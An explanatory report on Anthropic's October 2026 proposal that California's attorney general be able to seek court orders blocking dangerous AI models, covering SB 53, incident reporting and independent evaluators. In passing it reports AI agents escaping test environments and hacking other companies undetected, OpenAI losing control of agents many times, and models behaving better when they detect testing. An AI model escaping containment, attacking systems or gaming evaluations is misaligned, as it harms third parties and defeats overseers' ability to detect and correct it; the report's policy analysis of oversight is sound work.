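# Anthropic's October 2026 proposal that California courts be able to block dangerous AI models

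## How Anthropic's letter to Governor Newsom came about

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. Four weeks later, on 15 October, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, sent him a letter proposing that the state be able to go to court to stop a dangerous model. "When a review finds a model poses a serious risk," Anthropic wrote, "the government should be able to ask a court to block it." Courtney Rozen of Reuters quoted the letter in *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* (2026).

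The proposal concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which California law defines by the computing power a company uses to train them. Companies that train these models are frontier developers, and the state places most of its legal duties on "large" ones, which it defines by revenue. Anthropic is itself a large frontier developer, so the state could use the proposed power against Claude.

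Under Anthropic's proposal, California's attorney general could ask a judge to stop a company by issuing an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The attorney general is elected separately from the governor and already enforces SB 53, the frontier AI law that Newsom signed in September 2025. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court and faces penalties for that alone. An injunction can be issued before any harm has happened, while a fine usually follows a violation, so injunctions are useful for a technology whose worst accidents might be irreversible. In an emergency, a judge can also grant a temporary restraining order, a short injunction that lasts until the judge can hear both sides.

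### The September executive order

Newsom had rejected some of these ideas in 2024, when he vetoed an AI safety bill that would have required, among other things, a "kill switch" for developers to shut down a whole model quickly. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. In the preamble to his order, Newsom noted that some of this hacking had gone undetected for months. He also cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products.

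Some of the alarm came from inside the industry, and from Anthropic in particular. *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options* (Ruskin, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in early September while warning of a 10% chance that AI would kill all humans. Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. On 17 September protesters marched under the name "Stop the AI Race". Newsom cited calls of this kind in his preamble, noting that company leaders were themselves inviting stricter regulation. A month later Anthropic wrote to him with a proposal for it.

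On 18 September Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), a set of instructions to state agencies, much of which concerns deadlines. Earlier that month he had signed a law under which the state will certify "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that test a developer's models and check its safety claims. In the order, he gave the Government Operations Agency, which handles much of the state's internal administration, until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and procedures for these organizations. He also set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the agency's work under a companion law on AI auditors.

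Anthropic's letter was a response to the rest of the order. Newsom gave the same agency until 16 November, just under two months, to recommend amendments to the state's AI safety laws. It was to work with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and to consult "national experts". He wanted to know whether four ideas were technically feasible and whether they would do any good:

- requiring all large frontier developers to host independent verification organizations in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations;
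- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file, to standards that an independent verification organization finds adequate;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent verification organization checking on an ongoing basis that it works;
- widening the definition of the "critical safety incidents" that companies must report, so that it takes in a range of cases where a developer loses control of a model.

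Newsom imposed none of these measures. The headlines were mostly about the kill switch, but as Ruskin points out, Newsom had called only for a study of one. He did not ask about judges, injunctions or the attorney general, but he asked for recommendations on "at least" these four ideas, which allowed for others.

### The expert panel

Newsom named four advisers on 23 September. His office described their backgrounds in a press release, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026):

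- Jason Goldman, who sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years and later became the first chief digital officer at the White House.
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment and on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI.
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
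- Rob Reich, a professor at Stanford University who studies the governance of new technology, is a former senior adviser to the federal government's AI Safety Institute.

None of the current posts listed in the release is at an AI developer. According to the release, the proposals under consideration before Anthropic wrote included placing independent third parties inside frontier companies and requiring an emergency shutoff. In her statement, Nelson supported independent verification, auditing and mandatory transparency as lasting ways to hold powerful companies to account. Goldman thought the hardest questions included who checks a lab's safety claims and whether anyone can reliably shut a model down, but neither of them mentioned court orders.

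The order assigns the proposals to the Government Operations Agency, which must consult a panel of experts. Press accounts can give the impression that the panel was to write the proposals itself. Rozen, for example, reports that Newsom convened the experts to develop them. Anthropic therefore lobbied indirectly, writing to the governor, who would receive the recommendations, while the agency was still drafting them with the panel's advice.

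### The letter and its requests

Anthropic wrote 22 days after Newsom had named the panel and about a month before the agency's deadline. OpenAI sent its own recommendations on 20 October. Anthropic's letter stayed out of the news for twelve days, until Politico reported its details on 27 October. Reuters followed on 28 October with Rozen's report, for which an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the letter was authentic. The governor's office did not immediately respond to Reuters. A day later the technology site The Next Web carried a fuller list of the requests, by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. Between them the two reporters attribute these requests to Anthropic:

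- The state should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk.
- Outside safety auditors should work inside the leading AI companies.
- Companies should pay into a state-run fund instead of paying those auditors directly.
- Large developers should publish risk reports at least every six months.
- Shutdown measures should include targeted steps, such as turning off one AI agent or cutting off one customer's access.

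The court order is the only request for which there is a step-by-step account. According to Stanciuc, independent evaluators would report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause the model if there was a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The court could order the company not to release the model, use it internally or develop it further. An order that only blocked release would still let the company use the model internally, for instance to write code or help with research, which may happen long before any customer sees it.

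The fund addresses an old problem with auditing. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to go easy on that company, because a harsh report may lose the auditor its next contract. If the money passes through a state-run fund, the company still pays for the audit but loses that leverage over the auditor.

The two accounts of Anthropic's position on kill switches differ in emphasis. Rozen reports Anthropic's criticism that a legal requirement for switches that shut down entire models could give officials a "false sense of reassurance", and that narrower interventions would be more effective. Someone who read only that report might conclude that Anthropic opposed kill switches. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic agreed every leading AI company should be able to shut its models down quickly, but warned about a law that dealt only with shutdowns. The accounts are compatible, but Stanciuc's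 puts Anthropic much closer to Newsom.

Only the sentence about asking a court to block a model and the phrase "false sense of reassurance" are direct quotations from Anthropic, and the rest is paraphrase. Stanciuc relies on Politico for the attorney general's role in deciding when to go to court, so the condition of a "near-term risk of catastrophic harm" is a second-hand paraphrase. It also sounds stricter than the "serious risk" in the quoted sentence. Anthropic may have meant different thresholds for the evaluators' finding and the court application, or the reporters may have described a single threshold in different words.

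The reporting has even larger gaps on procedure. Neither Rozen nor Stanciuc reports what evidence a court would need to block a model, how quickly the attorney general or the judge would have to act, or how a company could appeal. A judge would need answers to all of these questions, either from a new statute or from the general law on injunctions.

Newsom had asked about auditors in the labs and about kill switches, and Anthropic replied on both. He had also asked who should check company documents. Anthropic's proposal for risk reports relates to that question, but it also wanted the reports issued every six months. Neither reporter mentions Newsom asking which incidents companies must report. His list included nothing like the court order or the state-run fund. Anthropic had raised the idea of a court order before. Rozen notes that the letter echoed the company's earlier policy proposals,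 and Anthropic had also circulated a similar draft federal bill.

Anthropic had a large stake in California's decision. It was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and the state was a customer. In June, Newsom's office had announced an agreement to make Claude available to all state agencies and to cities and counties (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership*, 2026). That same month, the Trump administration, citing national security, had ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off foreign access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Rozen, the executive branch both gave that order and later lifted it. Under the procedure Anthropic proposed to Newsom, officials would have to persuade a judge before a model could be blocked. That would protect the public only if judges could act in time, but it would also protect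 developers from officials who acted on weak grounds. Rozen does not suggest that the June order prompted the proposal.

### From a letter to a law

A letter of advice has no legal force. Newsom could adopt it, ignore it or pass it to the agency, and no company's duties would change in the meantime. A member of the California Legislature has to introduce a bill, both the Assembly and the Senate have to pass it, usually after amending it, and the governor then signs or vetoes it. A bill on court orders would have to specify what the press accounts leave open, including which models it covers and what the attorney general must prove.

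The executive order could not give courts the power to block AI models. Newsom used it to set deadlines for state agencies, but he asked the agency to study "amendments to existing state laws", which need a vote of the Legislature. Under its closing paragraph, the order also creates no rights that someone could enforce against the state.

The November deadline did create a possible faster route to legislation. Kuang pointed out that recommendations delivered by then could form the basis of a special legislative session, and the day before he signed the order, Newsom had floated the idea of calling one. In a special session, the Legislature meets at the governor's call and may pass laws only on the subjects he names. On 18 November, his office released the agency's recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They were also advisory,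 and included a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom's second and final term ends in January 2027, so unless the Legislature moves very fast, his successor will decide whether to sign or veto a bill on court orders.

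## What California's frontier AI law already requires

A bill based on Anthropic's letter would build on SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), which already requires frontier developers to tell the public and the state about dangerous models. Most of the law's duties concern documents. A large developer has to write and follow a safety policy, but it decides how safe a model has to be. It also has to publish some reports and send others to the state.

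After vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier models, and their report recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explains that lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they need. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. One of the paper's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who now works for Anthropic, also worked on the academics' report and praised SB 53 when Newsom signed it.

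### Which companies and models the law covers

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

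Smaller frontier developers need only publish a basic report with each release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Only large developers must have a safety framework or tell the state about risks from internal use, and only they face the law's civil penalties. A start-up with billions in investment and no product to sell could therefore train one of the most powerful models in the world and have very few duties to the state before releasing it.

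The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update these definitions. Only the Legislature can change them. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators raised the threshold and removed that power before they passed the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

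### Training and internal use

A hypothetical company with $2 billion in annual revenue starts training a model in January. It has a working version at the start of April, lets its own engineers use it over the summer and releases it on 15 September.

In January the state learns nothing, because SB 53 does not require a developer to register a model or announce a training run. Officials can read the company's published safety framework, as anyone can. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including:

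- the thresholds it uses to decide that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and its response when a model crosses one;
- its review of risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
- its handling of the risk that a model in internal use will get around the company's oversight.

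The company has to follow its framework, but it also chooses what goes in it. According to the committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, and developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Two companies could therefore set very different thresholds and both comply. A company can also change its thresholds. It has to review its framework once a year, and it has 30 days to publish any material change with a justification. As the statute is worded, a company could loosen a rule in early September, release a model under the looser rule on the 15th and explain the change at the end of the month.

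In April the engineers start using the model. SB 53 requires a public report only when a company makes a model available to outsiders, so none is due yet. But the company must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. If the company sent its last summary on 31 March, the office might first read about the new model at the end of June, after engineers had been using it for three months.

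SB 53 does not let the office demand the full assessment, test the model or order the company to stop using it. The office must restrict the summaries it receives to staff with a specific need to know. The law lets it share incident reports and whistleblower reports with other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries on internal use. The attorney general, who would bring the court application under Anthropic's proposal, might therefore never see the only document about an unreleased model that the company must send to the state. The public will not see it either. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public, but legislators removed that requirement.

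An employee could alert the attorney general sooner. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the law's term for the most serious accidents. They may go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

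In the hypothetical case, the attorney general could learn about the model in May from a tip of this kind, and could sue for a penalty before the release if the tip revealed a violation. If the tip revealed that the model was dangerous but the company was following the rules, the attorney general could warn the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but no one could use SB 53 to stop the model.

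These protections exclude most of a company's staff. Legislators also dropped contractors from them in 2025. Recommendations the state released in November 2026 would restore protection for contractors and extend it to former employees, as Khari Johnson reports in the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

### Incidents before release

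SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

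The reason probably lies in the definition, which covers only four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone;
- a model deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in doing so shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

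A hack that injures nobody doesn't fit the first or third category, and it fits the second only if it does enormous damage. The remaining category, deception, requires someone to judge how much the risk has grown. Similarly, if a foreign intelligence service stole the hypothetical model's weights in July, the theft alone would not require the company to report anything until someone got hurt.

Earlier drafts were broader, but an amendment listed by the committee limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, thinks Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower law. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, makes a similar criticism. It notes that the public learned about the recent breakouts from independent researchers, government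 evaluators, AI companies and the companies they had breached. OpenAI notified the European Union about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation either.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to get information in other ways. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Bonta's lawyers say the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts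 and redacted messages. If these allegations are true, the state still had no full account of OpenAI's incidents four months after the attack.

The November recommendations would cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and widen the range of incidents that companies must report. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the complaint. Under a 48-hour deadline, a company that noticed such an attack at the start would have to report it while it was still going on, instead of being allowed to wait until long after it had ended.

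But the 48-hour rule alone would not have required a report to the state about the Hugging Face attack, because the incident fell outside the definition. It also would not help when a company fails to notice an attack, at least if the 48 hours still start at discovery. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Wider reporting has political support. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor in January, has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting".

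The public learns little even when a company does report, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly overview that anonymizes and combines the details.

### Release, and what the state can do about it

On 15 September the company releases its model. It must publish a transparency report, but may do so the same day. Every frontier developer's report must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the other steps it took under its framework. It must state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it need not have involved any. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, provided it explains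 the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. No official has to approve the report, so the state may first read about the finished model's risks on the day customers start using it.

Now suppose the company candidly reports that the model can give expert-level help with making a biological weapon, that its safeguards should block nearly all such requests, and that this is good enough under its framework. The attorney general's experts read the report and think the safeguards are far too weak.

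SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. This company has done none of these things, so the attorney general has no case under SB 53, however dangerous the model is. The company's confidence in its safeguards may turn out to be misplaced, but the law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

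If the company had broken its own framework, only the attorney general could sue for a civil penalty, which could reach $1 million per violation depending on how serious it was. Legislators lowered that maximum from $10 million. For a developer that barely counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up and a public lawsuit is damaging in itself. Penalties of this size give companies some reason to report honestly and keep their promises. They may prevent a release that would break those promises, if the company expects the state to find out.

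SB 53's fines cannot take a model off the market. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. If the attorney general had sued and won, the company might have owed millions of dollars, but the model was already out. The problem is worse when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, because copies stay in circulation whatever the developer does next.

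SB 53 provides for injunctions in one situation, retaliation against a whistleblower. An employee punished for a protected disclosure can ask a superior court for temporary relief, but must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. An appeal does not suspend the court's order. A judge could order a company to reinstate an engineer it had fired for warning about a model, but SB 53 would not empower the judge to block the model itself.

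The attorney general can still use other laws, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. In his complaint against OpenAI, Bonta asks for an injunction under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the caption does not cite SB 53. He brought that case after an attack, whereas in the hypothetical case of 15 September nobody has been harmed yet.

### What Anthropic's proposal would add

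The six-monthly risk reports proposed in Anthropic's letter would benefit the public more than the state. The Office of Emergency Services already receives confidential summaries on internal use, every three months by default. Developers would have to publish the new reports, even in periods when they released nothing. Stanciuc does not specify whether the reports would cover models still used only internally. If they did, outsiders could learn about some models before launch.

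If reports were due at the end of March and the end of September, the hypothetical model could finish training, be used internally for five months and go on sale without appearing in any of them. A bill could prevent this by also requiring a report when a company begins to use a new model extensively.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to outside assessment, but it does not require any such assessment. The earlier version of the bill would have made independent audits compulsory from 2030, but legislators also removed that requirement. Under Anthropic's proposal, auditors inside the company could assess the model in April, without waiting for the next report, and warn the attorney general if it alarmed them. The state would then have a second opinion months before release, without relying on the company's summary or on an employee willing to come forward. Ziosi and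 her co-authors also conclude that California needs stronger outside evaluation and more information about serious incidents, and they describe SB 53 as a first step.

The court order would apply even to a company that follows every rule but still releases a dangerous model. The attorney general could act on a near-term risk, without waiting for a violation or an injury. A judge could stop the engineers from using the model in May, or stop the company from selling it in September.

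Under the state's own recommendations, California would set baseline standards for all AI developers instead of leaving this to the companies, and independent testing would run from training through deployment, according to the Governor of California. A company with weak safeguards could then be in violation even if it had fully followed its own framework. This would give the attorney general a much simpler case to prove, but only for dangers that the state had foreseen and written into a standard. The court order that Anthropic wants could also cover dangers nobody had foreseen, but a judge would have to decide, perhaps within days, how dangerous a new model was.

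## How independent evaluators would find and report a dangerous model

The attorney general must learn that a model is dangerous before asking a judge to block it, but SB 53 gives no state official the right to test models. Anthropic wants independent evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies and report risks to the attorney general. OpenAI also supported in-house auditors in its recommendations to Newsom, according to Stanciuc, but did not support court orders.

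### What evaluators would need to see

The press accounts of the letter do not describe what a company would have to show its evaluators. Anthropic had gone into more detail in June 2026, when it published a framework for regulating advanced AI alongside an essay by Amodei. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditing, quotes both. In the essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under the framework, developers would have to bring in at least one evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment, and provide:

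- access to their most capable models;
- unredacted copies of their latest risk report and of their system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and test results;
- reasonable answers to relevant questions about the models, the safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe.

The hypothetical company's engineers start using a new model in April, five months before its release. An evaluator there would need access to more than one version of the model. The version meant for customers refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it mostly measures how well the refusals work. Testing a version without those safeguards shows what someone could do with the model after stealing it, or what a customer could do after finding a way around the refusals.

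The evaluator would also need the company's own test results, including unflattering ones that never appeared in a formal report. Since engineers would be using the model all summer, the evaluator would have to know which internal systems the model could reach, who was monitoring it and what had already gone wrong. Two models with identical test scores can pose very different risks if only one can change the company's code without approval.

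Anthropic's list covers internal use least well. It includes models, reports and answers, but no right to inspect the company's records or interview staff the evaluator chooses. Other proposals go further. SB 315, which Illinois legislators passed in May, gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need. A federal discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give them timely access to unredacted materials, personnel and records. With Anthropic's list alone, an evaluator could miss something important by not asking about it, even if the company answered every question honestly.

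Working inside the company would help evaluators with this. Newsom's order asked about periodic audits, and an evaluator who visited in March and September would miss the model's whole period of internal use. One who worked in the building might hear about it in the first week. But evaluators who spend months alongside a company's engineers may come to trust them too much, and every outsider with access to an unreleased model is one more person for a spy to target.

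### From a finding to the attorney general

Under the June framework, the evaluator would mainly produce a public review of the developer's latest risk report. The evaluator would assess whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous its analysis is and whether its redactions are appropriate, and would note any disagreement with the developer about the overall level of risk. Evaluators would have to keep trade secrets and national security matters confidential but could publish almost anything else, including complaints about the company's conduct during the review.

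The letter to Newsom also proposes that evaluators warn the attorney general about a dangerous model. A public review of a six-monthly report would come too late in an emergency, and an evaluator can't responsibly publish the details of how a model helps someone make a weapon. The evaluator could send the attorney general those details on the day it discovers the danger.

Suppose that in May the evaluator finds that the hypothetical model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and that a simple trick gets around its safeguards. The evaluator would probably show the company first, in case the result was a mistake. Often the company would then fix the problem, and the case would not need to go to court. But the company might dispute the result and ask for more tests while it kept using the model. A bill would have to limit how long the evaluator could wait before going to the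 attorney general.

Neither Rozen nor Stanciuc mentions a deadline for this step. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published a day after the date on the letter, reportedly allows 72 hours for reporting a serious finding. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents. A lot would depend on when the 72 hours began. An evaluator might see a worrying result on Monday, reproduce it on Wednesday and feel sure of it two weeks later. A company could gain weeks by asking for one more test if the period began only when the evaluator felt sure, but starting it at the first worrying result would send the attorney general many false alarms.

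The June framework's confidentiality rules could also hinder evaluators' warnings. A useful warning might describe how the model works or contain information that bears on national security, so a bill would need an exception for reports to the attorney general. Otherwise the company might sue an evaluator who gave a full warning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the academics' report that preceded SB 53, recommended "safe harbors," or legal protections, for third-party evaluators. Extending SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors might not be enough, because evaluators paid from a state fund might not count as the company's contractors.

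The compulsory audits that legislators cut from SB 53 in 2025 would have created a similar channel. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, auditors would have had access to any materials they reasonably needed, and the attorney general would have received the results. Those auditors would have checked whether a company was following its own safety protocol, so a company with a weak protocol could have passed, whereas the evaluators in Anthropic's proposal would assess the danger a model poses.

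### What California has already enacted

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluation, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires AI companies to give evaluators access.

SB 813 creates the official status of independent verification organization. The Government Operations Agency must write the rules for awarding it, and Newsom's executive order moved the deadline up from January 2028. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must show that they are competent and describe the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical experts and whether the company they assess controls them. It must also set up a procedure for suspending or terminating an organization's status that takes account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports, cybersecurity lapses and several other failings.

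Each organization must report once a year to the agency and the Legislature on its own methods, governance and any relevant changes in its funding. SB 813 does not require the report to include findings about any model, and it does not give the organization a right of access to one. The law also states that it does not require anyone to hire an independent verification organization or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in the state.

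AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Newsom's earlier deadline for the agency's own work does not change that date. A covered audit checks the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. It could therefore establish that a company had followed SB 53 without determining whether its newest model was dangerous.

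AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to give its report to the company it audited, but not to the state. The report must identify deficiencies, suggest remedies where appropriate and disclose any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The auditor must keep its supporting documents for at least ten years, so the attorney general could at least subpoena them later. AB 1405 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

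Under both laws, then, a company could decline to be evaluated. SB 813 offers one small inducement to agree, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from AI may treat an audit to the agency's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the attorney general would originally have chosen private bodies to certify AI models. One draft offered a much stronger inducement, because courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped the presumption and took the job of choosing evaluators away from the attorney general, who would receive the evaluators' warnings under Anthropic's proposal.

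Anthropic's proposal would therefore need a further law that made evaluation compulsory, gave evaluators access and specified when they should alert the attorney general. The state's November recommendations cover part of this. They would make independent testing mandatory and have the state license independent verification organizations, revoking the licenses of those that lacked independence or technical expertise, the Lost Coast Outpost reports. Losing a license would be a more serious threat than losing official status under SB 813, because if every large developer had to use a licensed evaluator, an evaluator without a license would lose its main source of work.

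### Who would pay evaluators, and who would choose them

Anthropic told Newsom that companies should pay into a state-run fund instead of paying evaluators directly. Its federal draft is reportedly more lenient and lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. SB 813 has much the same rule. An independent verification organization may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but may not accept terms that tie the fee to its conclusions.

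Such a rule prevents a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but it does little to reduce an evaluator's fear of losing the next contract.

A state-run fund solves that problem only if companies also lose the power to choose their evaluators. If the fund paid every evaluator the same fee but each company picked its own from an approved list, evaluators with a reputation for harshness would get no work. Stanciuc does not report who would choose the evaluators under Anthropic's proposal, or how the state would set each company's contribution.

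The November recommendations suggest that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, but do not propose it. They also propose a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, so companies would apparently still pay auditors themselves. A bill could combine state assignment with Anthropic's fund. The fund would work better if the state assigned the evaluators, and state assignment would work better if companies could not negotiate the fees.

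Anthropic asked for much less in its federal draft than in its California proposal. The federal draft lets evaluators certify themselves and sets no standards or licensing requirements for them, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That seems likely if companies can both choose and pay their auditors. The draft is also weaker than Anthropic's June framework, which suggested that governments develop standards for evaluators, explore licensing and arrange public or pooled funding. After critics objected to the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs suggested that later proposals would address some of its problems.

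Evaluators depend on AI companies for capable models as well as fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation. METR used the credits for a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A state fund could have paid for this, but METR would still have needed a model capable of the work.

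The surcharge might eventually help evaluators, because its proceeds would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. In 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the cluster as a resource for AI research and safety testing. Evaluators could run some of their analysis there, but they would still need the developer's cooperation to test its unreleased models.

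Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them. A company can currently end an evaluator's access at any time, so an evaluator might soften a sentence or leave out a doubtful result without being asked. Even with a fund and state assignment, some of this pressure would remain unless the law also gave evaluators a right of access, because a company could still reward friendly evaluators with fuller answers and earlier access.

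### Too few evaluators, and dangers they miss

California may not have enough evaluators. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. These groups represent companies that would rather avoid audits, but Anthropic's June framework partly supports their point by asking governments to fund organizations that want to become evaluators.

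Money is probably the easier part. Investigations on METR's scale, run twice a year at each of five large developers, would cost about $4 million a year in credits. That is less than 1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company California counts as a large frontier developer.

Finding people is harder because many of those who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the company for the subject matter being audited. The rule is sensible, but it leaves even fewer people to choose from. Illinois will need auditors too, because SB 315 requires large developers to hire them every year.

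Legislators loosened AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit, which may make auditors easier to recruit but less independent. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only bars the individuals on an audit from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on it, so someone could sign a favorable report and apply to the company days later.

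The shortage would also make it harder to discipline bad evaluators. If only three organizations in the country could test a frontier model for biological risks, California would hesitate to revoke any of their licenses.

Even a well-staffed and independent evaluator can miss a danger. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but if a test finds nothing, the evaluator may only have used the wrong prompts or run out of time. Some models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. A company can also make a model more dangerous after the evaluation by giving it new tools or wider access to the company's systems. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

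A clean report would therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe. But if the attorney general later tried to block the model on other grounds, the company's lawyers would still show the judge that a state-licensed evaluator had found nothing wrong.

An evaluator could also see the danger and not tell the state. An auditor could comply with AB 1405 by describing the problem fully in its report to the company and telling nobody else. AB 1405 does forbid auditors to stop employees from going to the attorney general, or to punish them for it, if the employees reasonably believe that the auditor has violated AB 1405. But a junior evaluator who thought her employer had been honest but far too relaxed about a dangerous model might not be protected.

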